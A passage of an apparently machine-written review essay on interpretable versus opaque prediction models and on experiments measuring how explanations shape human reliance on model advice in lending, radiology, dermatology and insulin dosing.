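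This result warrants caution because the winning model's inventors ran the comparison themselves, and about half of these borrowers defaulted, far more than most lenders see. The external risk estimate also summarizes other risk markers, so a reader can trace a prediction back to that estimate but not to the markers behind it.

The team doubted that FICO would want to release an interpretable model, because such a model is "not usually desirable from a business perspective". Lenders may therefore never look for an interpretable model if a contest or regulator requires only explanations.

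Opaque models did better in a more recent comparison. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. Logistic regression with a penalty to keep its weights small reached an AUC of 0.734, while a neural network reached 0.792.

The network also widened the gap in approval rates between groups. Alcarva measured this with the disparate-impact ratio, which is the approval rate in a disadvantaged group divided by the rate among other applicants. The ratio was 0.58 for the network and 0.67 for logistic regression, although the regression used no sensitive attributes.

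Adjusting the models for fairness removed much of this disparity. One method raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, both still better than plain logistic regression's. So the simple model was not fair to begin with, and there were other ways to get a fairer result. But logistic regression is a poor proxy for interpretable models in general, and the gap of 0.058 might be smaller for an additive model like the one in the FICO contest.

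### What the asthma example adds

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues drew wide attention to the false link between asthma and a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Their additive model had a separate term for each fact about a patient, so doctors could see that the asthma term lowered the predicted risk, recognise the mistake and correct that one term.

A neural network could learn the same pattern without making it visible. Removing the asthma term from the additive model could lower its measured accuracy on the same records while making it safer for deciding who needs urgent care. An interpretable model that is only as accurate as an opaque one may therefore be the better model.

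This advantage depends on someone who knows the subject reading the model. Even they could miss a false pattern that looks medically plausible, however many times they read it. A post-hoc explanation might also have revealed the asthma pattern, though less reliably.

People who can read a model can also use it to improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures, including manhole fires, in New York City from messy records that went back to the nineteenth century. On the same data, the methods her team tried differed in accuracy by 1% at most. Power engineers could comment on the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the records and refine the problem. This improved accuracy more than changing the method did.

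### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models so often keep up. Breiman, a statistician, used the name "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all of these models. In the notation of *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), if $f^*$ is the best model in a family $\mathcal{F}$ and $\epsilon$ is the loss of accuracy that somebody will tolerate, the set is

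$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathrm{Loss}(f) \le \mathrm{Loss}(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

with the loss measured on the training data.

Rudin's argument starts from noise, meaning outcomes that the recorded facts do not determine. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and 20 of them later default. Any model must give all 100 the same prediction, so it makes at least 20 mistakes, whether it has three rules or a million weights. Noise also makes complicated models fit chance patterns in the training data, so they predict new cases less accurately. Analysts respond by restricting the models, and many of the restricted models then perform about equally well.

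Second, simple models can often imitate complicated ones. A smooth curve of risk against age, for example, is close to a staircase with five steps. If the Rashomon set includes a complicated model and everything similar to it, one of those similar models is probably simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which this can be proved.

Without those assumptions, the argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a simple, accurate model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the rule of thumb that the Rashomon set is probably large if several very different methods perform about equally on the data. The FICO data meet this condition, since logistic regression, XGBoost and the best neural network scored within 0.001 of each other once the facts were grouped into ranges. Alcarva's data look less promising by this test.

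Rudin would reply that logistic regression on raw inputs is too simple. Its score can only rise or fall steadily with age, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can follow that curve. She thinks Breiman believed in a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity partly because he had only linear models and crude decision trees to compare with complicated models.

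When the Rashomon set is large, two models in it can be equally accurate overall and still make different predictions for the same person. With an interpretable model, a rejected loan applicant can see which rule applied, but another equally accurate model might have approved the loan.

### Benchmarks on tables of data

Rudin wrote in 2025 that complicated neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. Recent benchmarks are evidence against this as a general rule. For *TabArena* (2025), Erickson, Purucker and colleagues checked 1,053 datasets by hand, kept 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks, and tested 16 kinds of model on them.

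The main interpretable model in TabArena was the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns a curve for each input variable and can add terms for pairs of variables. TabArena ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. The last column below converts each rating gap into the explainable boosting machine's expected share of wins.

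| Model, in its best version | Elo | Expected wins for the explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 17% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 20% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 29% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | – |
| Linear models | 919 | 90% |

The interpretable model usually loses to the best opaque ones, but Elo scores depend only on which model wins, not by how much. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.9094 on 24 real datasets, while the explainable boosting machine and XGBoost both had about 0.908. On 16 artificial datasets, the explainable boosting machine came first.

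An average can hide large losses on particular tasks. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression came close to XGBoost on some datasets and did much worse on others. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974 on macro F1, a measure that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight. A single decision tree scored 0.932 on the same dataset, and a neural network that its developers class as interpretable scored 0.955. One bad result for logistic regression therefore does not prove that every interpretable model will fail.

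Additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of several facts (*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, 2026). Suppose a drug works only for patients who have exactly one of two equally common gene variants. Neither variant is informative by itself, so a model that adds up separate effects can do no better than guess. Adding a term for the pair solves this, but combinations of four or five facts soon become too complicated to read.

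It is hard to tell in advance which interpretable method will suit a dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. For predicting a quantity, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually did best. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most loan and bail decisions, the ranking was not stable, and measurable features of the data were little help in choosing a method. An organisation therefore has to try several methods before it can say that no interpretable model is good enough.

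#### Pretrained models

The strongest challenge to Rudin's claim comes from pretrained tabular models. Their developers train a large network in advance, mostly on artificial tables. A lender then gives the network its past loans and a new application, and gets a prediction without training a model. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first TabPFN model (2023) could handle about 1,000 rows, while TabICLv2 (2026) can handle a million.

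*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a paper by the developers of one such model, reports that pretrained models and automated systems that tune and combine many models now fill TabArena's top ten. These are harder to follow than a decision tree or even an ordinary neural network trained for one task, because each prediction depends on a whole table of past cases.

Tabular foundation models do not outperform other models on every dataset. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored lower than XGBoost on two collections of intensive-care records, with 0.792 against 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.759 against 0.792 on eICU.

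*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) proposes a partly interpretable model. It predicts with a weighted average of past outcomes, so a user can see which earlier cases counted and how much. It was right 82.87% of the time on 55 datasets, against 83.33% for the best version of the opaque model it was based on. But an opaque network still determines which past cases resemble the new one, so a rejected loan applicant could learn which defaulters the model compared them with, but not why those defaulters were treated as similar.

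TabArena includes only datasets that researchers can fairly split at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Its results therefore do not establish how any of these models would perform in use. A lender whose customers change from year to year would need a separate test on later applications.

### Images, free text and language models

Rudin's argument assumes that outcomes are noisy and that inputs already mean something to people. Neither is true of ordinary photographs. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so noise doesn't limit accuracy, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that complicated networks have a large advantage on such images.

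Medical scans are a mixed case. Even a perfect scan can't show for certain whether a patient will die within a year, but a model still has to build useful features from the pixels before it can predict anything.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, for instance, it matches the bird's head, throat and feathers to stored examples and adds up the similarities to get its answer. She reported in 2018 that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on.

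The comparison is part of the calculation, so it is not a post-hoc explanation. However, the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a user can see that it matched one throat to another without knowing whether the match was based on colour, shape or background. A radiologist would have the same difficulty with a shadow on a lung.

People can sometimes turn free text into a table before fitting a simple model. The New York records included notes typed by dispatchers, and Rudin's team built meaningful features from the data for its simple models. This takes work, and the models can't use any information the features leave out.

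There is no such route to an interpretable version of systems that write text or answer open questions, as Moshkovitz and colleagues accept. Accepting a poor explanation of one of these systems therefore does not take the place of building an interpretable version, though it could still take the place of better testing or a decision not to use the system. A bank that used a language model to score a table of incomes and debts, however, would still have interpretable alternatives to try.

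### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can be harder to build. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

Computing time is rarely a serious obstacle, however. In Erickson and colleagues' tests, tuning and training took about 22 minutes per 1,000 rows for the explainable boosting machine, 7 minutes for LightGBM and 109 minutes for RealMLP. The need for skilled labour is a bigger obstacle. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand. Pretrained models make the opaque option even more convenient, since they can work well without tuning.

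Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy is at stake. Suppose Alcarva's lender receives 10,000 applications and refuses the 2,000 that look riskiest. At a default rate of 15.2%, 1,520 of the applicants would default. If the scores of defaulters and of repayers each follow a bell curve, with equal spread, the two AUCs imply roughly these results:

| Per 10,000 applications | Logistic regression (AUC 0.734) | Neural network (AUC 0.792) |
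|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 682 | 805 |
| Defaulters given a loan | 838 | 715 |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 1,318 | 1,195 |

The network would avoid 123 more defaults and refuse 123 fewer people who would have repaid. At €5,000 per default, the lender would save about €615,000, enough to pay several analysts. The AUC gap of about 0.0014 between LightGBM and the explainable boosting machine would amount to only about three defaults at this lender, or €15,000. A lender would have little reason to give up a model that its staff and customers can read for a saving that small.

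The lender should seriously try to build an interpretable model before crediting the network with its full lead of 123 defaults. If dividing the facts into ranges raised logistic regression's AUC by 0.030, as it did on the FICO data, that lead would shrink to about 60 defaults. The lender would also have to confirm the gain on later applicants, because a model can score well on old records by using a false pattern like the one for asthma.

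## Experiments on people who decide with explanations

A lender that keeps an opaque model because no interpretable one performs nearly as well still has to decide whether to show its loan officers an explanation with each score. If explanations cause misplaced trust, officers who see them will follow the model more often when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same predictions, adding explanations for only one group, and counting how many decisions each group gets right.

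### The comparison that isolates the explanation

Many studies compare people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see neither. If the first group does better, the prediction may be the only reason. Measuring what the explanation adds requires a comparison group that sees the prediction but not the explanation.

Researchers also need to score right and wrong predictions separately. For a yes-or-no decision,

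$$\text{accuracy} = aF + (1-a)R$$

where $a$ is the share of cases the model gets right, $F$ is how often people follow it when it is right, and $R$ is how often they reject it when it is wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people more inclined to agree with the model, so that $F$ rises from 80% to 90% and $R$ falls from 60% to 40%. The effect on accuracy then depends on the model:

| Share of predictions that are right | Accuracy with the prediction alone | Accuracy with the explanation added |
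|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 78% | 85% |
| 60% | 72% | 70% |

The explanation has the same effect on people in every row, but it looks helpful with a good model and harmful with a poor one. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* corresponds to the first row because it included only cases where the advice was correct. Someone who agreed with all the advice would have scored perfectly, so the reported improvement can't show whether the explanations also caused over-reliance.

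A person may make the same mistake as the model without its help, so a low $R$ does not always indicate over-reliance. For numerical estimates, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) counts over-reliance only when someone relies on the model even though their own estimate was better.

### A small average gain

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks with right and wrong answers. It compared people given explanations with unaided people (about 4,600 participants) and with people who saw only a prediction (about 7,700 participants).

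The studies used different tasks, so Haag converted each result to a standardised effect size. Apart from a small correction for sample size, this is

$$g = \frac{\text{mean accuracy with explanations} - \text{mean accuracy without}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy between people}}$$

An effect size of 1 means that the average person with explanations scored one standard deviation higher than the average person without them. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how much scores vary between people. The last two columns below translate Haag's results, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

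| Explanation and prediction compared with | Effect size | Gain in accuracy | Chance that a random person with explanations beats a random person without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 5.2 points | 64% |
| Prediction alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.9 points | 53% |
| Prediction alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.5 points | 51% |
| Prediction alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 2.8 points | 58% |

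Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as how it assigned people to groups and whether it dropped participants afterwards. The gain of 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias could be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07, just short of statistical significance.

The kind of explanation made no reliable difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar examples, and -0.02 for counterfactuals. Counterfactuals were meant to tell people such as rejected applicants what to change, but the participants were deciding cases, so the last figure is not a fair test of that use.

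An average near zero could mean that explanations do little, or that they help in some cases and harm in others. Haag could not separate results by model accuracy because too few studies reported it or it varied too little between them. Individual trials that recorded what people did with right and wrong predictions are more informative.

### When the model is wrong

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. In a 2023 trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw predictions from both ordinary and deliberately biased models. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations of the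 predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it as a model for pneumonia. Its heat maps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in the other conditions:

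| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps recovered only about two of them. That recovery could easily be due to chance, although the trial was too small to rule out a recovery of up to seven points.

Many clinicians followed the model's prediction even when the heat map pointed to the irrelevant cue. The previous sections gave many reasons to doubt that a heat map shows what a model relies on, but better explanation methods would not have solved this problem by themselves. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that a model could be systematically biased against certain patients, so many may not have realised what a bright collarbone on the map meant. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it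 communicates.

Lay people are even easier to mislead with a fluent explanation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an image classifier. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two.

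Everyone saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar images, or a paragraph of reasons for the prediction generated by the language model GPT-4V. Without help, people were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
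|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | -14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | -15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | -17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | -21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the classifier was right also did more harm when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern if explanations make people more willing to agree with the classifier but no better at judging when to. The differences in the last column were too small to be conclusive. Wrong language-model explanations did more harm than the bare prediction, by a margin that was only just statistically significant.

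These figures imply that, if people's habits stayed the same, the language-model explanation would give higher average accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time. A company that reported only average accuracy could therefore truthfully advertise the explanation as an improvement. But patients whose moles the classifier misjudged, some of whom would have melanoma, would be worse off.

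### Explanations that people can check

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from an experiment at a Siemens plant in Switzerland, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 48 workers who knew the products. Each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from a model, and about half also saw a heat map from the model marking possible defects.

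Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards and the share of defective boards that a worker judged correctly. It was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heat map. Workers with the heat map found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for those with only the score, and took no longer. Almost three-quarters of the workers with the heat map did better than the model alone.

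The team then repeated the experiment online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% with the score alone to 83.8% with a heat map. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

The overall results look similar, but the radiologists used the heat maps differently from the factory workers:

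| Response to the model | Factory, score alone | Factory, with heat map | X-rays, score alone | X-rays, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers became better at both. The radiologists followed the model more often whether it was right or wrong, as the lay people did in the skin experiment. They still performed better overall because the model was usually right. Senoner and colleagues do not say whether the drop from 57.7% to 50.8% was statistically significant.

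The results probably differed in part because the explanation was easier to check in one task than in the other. A worker whose heat map marks a corner of a circuit board can compare that corner with the faultless board and see whether a part is missing, without knowing why the model flagged it. A radiologist who looks where the map points may find a faint shadow that could be a lesion or a blood vessel, and the map does not help her decide which. If so, the factory heat map helped mainly by showing workers where to look, and a model trained to output the location of the defect might have been just as useful.

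The factory trial covers one shift at one plant, and defects and lesions were more common than these workers and radiologists usually see. Still, the participants were experienced people doing realistic work, and the experiments compared explanations with the prediction alone. Heat maps on Jabbour's ordinary models produced a smaller gain, 1.5 points. Senoner and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians also saw biased models in the same session, which could have made them less trusting.

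### Reasons in words

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists type a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without a language model. The other three groups saw output from GPT-4, which was either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

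Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than the unaided group by 12.2 percentage points, than the group with the single diagnosis by 7.2 points, and than the group with the list by 9.7 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors catch the model's mistakes.

Their figures support this only for the comparison with the list. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, using the first diagnosis for the list.

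| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed it when diagnosis and reasons were right | Followed it when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists with the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses as often as those with the single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also correct on one more case in twenty when it wrote out its reasoning, which could account for up to about five of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But the reasoning gave no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format. The gain over the single diagnosis was also not significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills.

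With the list, radiologists followed the first diagnosis 80% of the time when it was wrong and badly justified. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, so the format should have made this error less likely. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage people from considering others.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found no gain in accuracy from written explanations. Their 320 online participants predicted whether people earned above a certain income or whether students would pass a course. GPT-4o gave them predictions, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

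People who read neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong, so their accuracy did not improve. Extremely persuasive explanations did not raise agreement further, but they made people slower. About 30% of those who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation did better than the model, compared with about 23% of those who read a persuasive one, though this difference could be due to chance.

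### Good and bad explanations

If people benefited from explanations because they understood them, they should benefit less from bad ones. The evidence is mixed. Three dermatologists rated the explanations in the skin experiment for correctness and usefulness. When the classifier was right, lay people did better with low-quality language-model explanations than with low-quality heat maps or similar images. In one case, GPT-4V's explanation for a wrong prediction of melanoma was that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match, which someone without medical training would have found hard to dispute.

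In the radiology trial, doctors who read step-by-step reasoning followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% of the time when it was right. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately faulty explanations in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for hospital patients, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with both the recommendation and an explanation. The explanation was a list of the factors that had raised or lowered the recommendation, computed with an extension of SHAP that also covers pairs of factors. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled these lists without telling the clinicians, so that each factor appeared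 with another factor's contribution.

When doctors saw genuine explanations, the doses they chose were on average 0.89 units from the dose an expert panel had chosen, compared with 1.01 units when they saw only the recommended dose and 1.14 units when they worked without the model. The improvement from adding explanations could be due to chance. Shuffled explanations reduced the benefit and sometimes turned it into harm, especially for the less experienced doctors. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so some of the change may have been in how sure the doctors felt. But the effect of shuffling suggests that the doctors read the explanations and were not simply reassured by their presence.

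He and colleagues created another problem with the genuine explanations by adding penalties to the calculation to favour explanations that agreed with medical knowledge. In one example, a patient's insulin dose had gone down and his blood sugar had gone up. The original explanation said that this combination had lowered the model's recommended dose, which made no medical sense. After the team added a penalty, the explanation said that the combination had raised the recommended dose.

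The correction changed the explanation but not the model. If the original explanation was accurate, the correction hid a fault in the model. The researchers treated the odd result as an error in the explanation and do not report testing whether the model behaved that way. Experts judged the corrected explanations to be better, but they did so by comparing them with medical knowledge. Like scoring heat maps against radiologists' outlines, this can favour a plausible explanation over an accurate one. He and colleagues had deployed their system at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai in December 2022.

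### Why experience seems to protect people

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin condition in a photograph. Without help, the physicians gave the right condition as their first answer 11.5% of the time, and the model's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose most with the prediction alone, by about 26 points, and least with the language-model explanation, by about 18, though this difference could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

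In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author's interpretation of the difference between clinicians and lay people. On this view, a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the model against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

That is plausible, but the physicians may have resisted bad advice less well than the experiment suggests. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had much less accuracy to lose than the lay participants, who were right 70% of the time on their simpler task. A wrong suggestion could have replaced one of the physicians' wrong answers with another without changing their scores.

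To account for the difference in tasks, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed a participant as deferential if the participant got every case wrong that the model got wrong. More students than physicians were deferential. But each person saw only two or three cases that the model got wrong, and a physician who ignored the model would have got two such cases wrong about 78% of the time. The measure therefore reflects a lack of skill as well as deference, which also weakens the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate to begin with.

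In the insulin experiment, explanations also affected beginners more. Clinicians with one to three years of experience improved significantly with the full system, while senior clinicians barely changed, and the faulty explanations hurt the junior group most. But each group had only four people, and all of them saw the explanations last, after earlier sessions with the same cases.

Experience does not always predict who will benefit from explanations. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's estimate and 14.3 days once they also saw explanations. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including years of experience,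 predicted who would do worse. The clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them were mostly right.

This experiment used the type of model that Rudin recommends for images, which compares parts of each picture with parts of its training pictures. The model's explanations were therefore not post-hoc, yet the result resembles those for heat maps. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but the experiment gives no sign that an interpretable image model solves over-reliance. Haag found that post-hoc explanations dominated the studies and left the comparison with interpretable models to future research.

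Small samples are common in this field. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations and called the evidence "methodologically fragile". They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. They also found hints that explanations built on similar examples or medical concepts improve decisions, while heat maps and other attributions more often improve only clinicians' opinions of the system. Haag's comparison found no such difference between types of explanation, though it covered all kinds of tasks and excluded many studies that Ud Din and Kemna's review would accept.

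### Feedback and the order of advice

People can learn when to trust a model if they find out which of its predictions were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 74 studies and found that only ten had a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 decisions with no practice.

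They compared the person and the model working together with whichever of the two did better alone, so a positive effect size means that the pair beat both. This is a harder test than Haag's, because adding a person to a very accurate model can easily make the result worse.

| Condition | Effect size | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | -0.31 | -0.48 to -0.11 | 148 |
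| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | -0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience which ones to believe. For example, a radiologist might notice after twenty cases that the model is usually wrong when its heat map marks the edge of the image.

This is the most hopeful result for defenders of explanations, but it is tentative. The positive estimate comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study varied feedback as part of its experiment, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other study characteristics, and the direction of the effect stayed the same.

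Marusich and colleagues did tell their participants the right answer after every decision, and the explanations still did not make them more accurate. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from. Feedback can also help people use explanations only if the explanations contain some clue to the model's mistakes, and GPT-4o's may have sounded much the same whether it was right or wrong.

Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or missing. A lender may wait a year to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so a loan officer could read thousands of explanations without discovering which were misleading. A factory that tests each circuit board after inspection can discover misleading explanations much more easily.

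The timing of the advice may matter too. Xu and colleagues had some participants decide before seeing the model's suggestion, while others saw it from the start. More people deferred to the model when they saw its suggestion first. The increase among physicians was largest with language-model explanations, at 19 percentage points. The increase among lay people averaged 8.4 points and could have been due to chance. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

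This gives some support to the proposal by Hatherley and colleagues that software should make doctors record their own judgement first. But committing to an answer could also make people ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect when they saw them afterwards. A hospital would have to decide whether it is more worried about doctors following bad advice or ignoring good advice, which depends on how often its model is wrong.

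### From a single session to an institution

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the model and the participants worked with it briefly. The participants couldn't replace it with an interpretable one, demand more testing or stop using it. The results can therefore show that an explanation led a radiologist to accept a wrong diagnosis, but not that it led a hospital to keep the model.

The experiments do suggest one way this could happen, because explanations sometimes make people more confident without making them clearly more accurate. The clinicians in the insulin study rated their confidence at 7.8 out of 10 with the recommended dose alone and 8.5 with an explanation, although the gain in accuracy could have been due to chance. The physicians in the skin study became significantly more confident only with heat maps or language-model explanations, even though the prediction alone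 improved their accuracy most. If a hospital judged a system by how its doctors felt about using it, explanations could help keep a mediocre model in use.

More confidence is not always a bad sign, since the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with language-model explanations than without the model. Explanations may also put people off using models. After the ultrasound experiment, the clinicians were less willing to use such models in their own practice than before, with average agreement falling from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. One said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The researchers asked about willingness only before and after the whole experiment, so the explanations may not have caused the drop.

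The trials are more directly relevant to regulation. The FDA has asked developers to make the logic of medical models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This protects patients only if clinicians notice when the logic is bad, and in Jabbour's trial the heat maps did not reliably help them do so. A regulator that accepted such maps in place of a test for bias would be relying on a safeguard that failed in that trial. An experiment on clinicians cannot show whether any regulator has done this.

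A direct test of entrenchment would have to take place in organisations. Researchers could give the same opaque model to several hospitals, provide explanations to a random half, and wait a few years to see which hospitals restricted, retested or replaced it. They would also have to tell every hospital about any interpretable model that performed as well. None of the trials described here did anything like this.

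## Surveys and interviews on how organisations use explanations

Without an experiment on whole hospitals or banks, the best evidence comes from asking the people who build, buy and work with opaque models. An engineer may use an explanation to find a fault, a risk team to approve a model, a supplier to reassure a client, and a lender to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. Explanations are most likely to entrench harmful practices when they are used to approve a model or reassure a client, because those are the points where somebody could have turned the model down.

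### Who uses the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2019) reported some of the earliest interviews on this question. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation tools, led about twenty interviews with technology and finance teams that did not yet use such tools. In the main part of the study, the researchers asked roughly thirty people in about twenty companies and non-profit organisations why they used explanations, which kinds they used, and what the benefits and shortcomings were.

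Most explanations in use went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models, and few went to the people affected by a model's decisions. Engineers are also the group best able to check an explanation.

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners to describe a recent project that used explanations. Respondents could give more than one answer to each question.

| Question | Answer | People, out of 34 |
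|---|---|---|
| What was the explanation for? | Understanding patterns in data | 20 |
| | Increasing trust | 20 |
| | Debugging the model | 18 |
| | Complying with regulations | 3 |
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
| | Popular | 16 |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 10 |
| How did you check it? | Compared it with expert knowledge | 15 |
| | Sanity checks | 13 |
| | Quantitative measures | 12 |
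| | A study with users | 4 |

Increasing trust was a more common goal than debugging, which fits Rudin's worry that explanations serve to reassure people. Only three people mentioned regulations, but the sample included researchers, who may have no regulator to satisfy. A bank's compliance staff might answer differently.

Twenty-six of the 34 said that explanations had helped significantly or moderately. But 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, 15 had trouble explaining the results to end users, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that organisations often generate explanations, then discard them without acting on them. An explanation that nobody acts on can't fix a model, but if kept on file it could still satisfy a reviewer who only checks that one exists.

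### Data scientists who misread their tools

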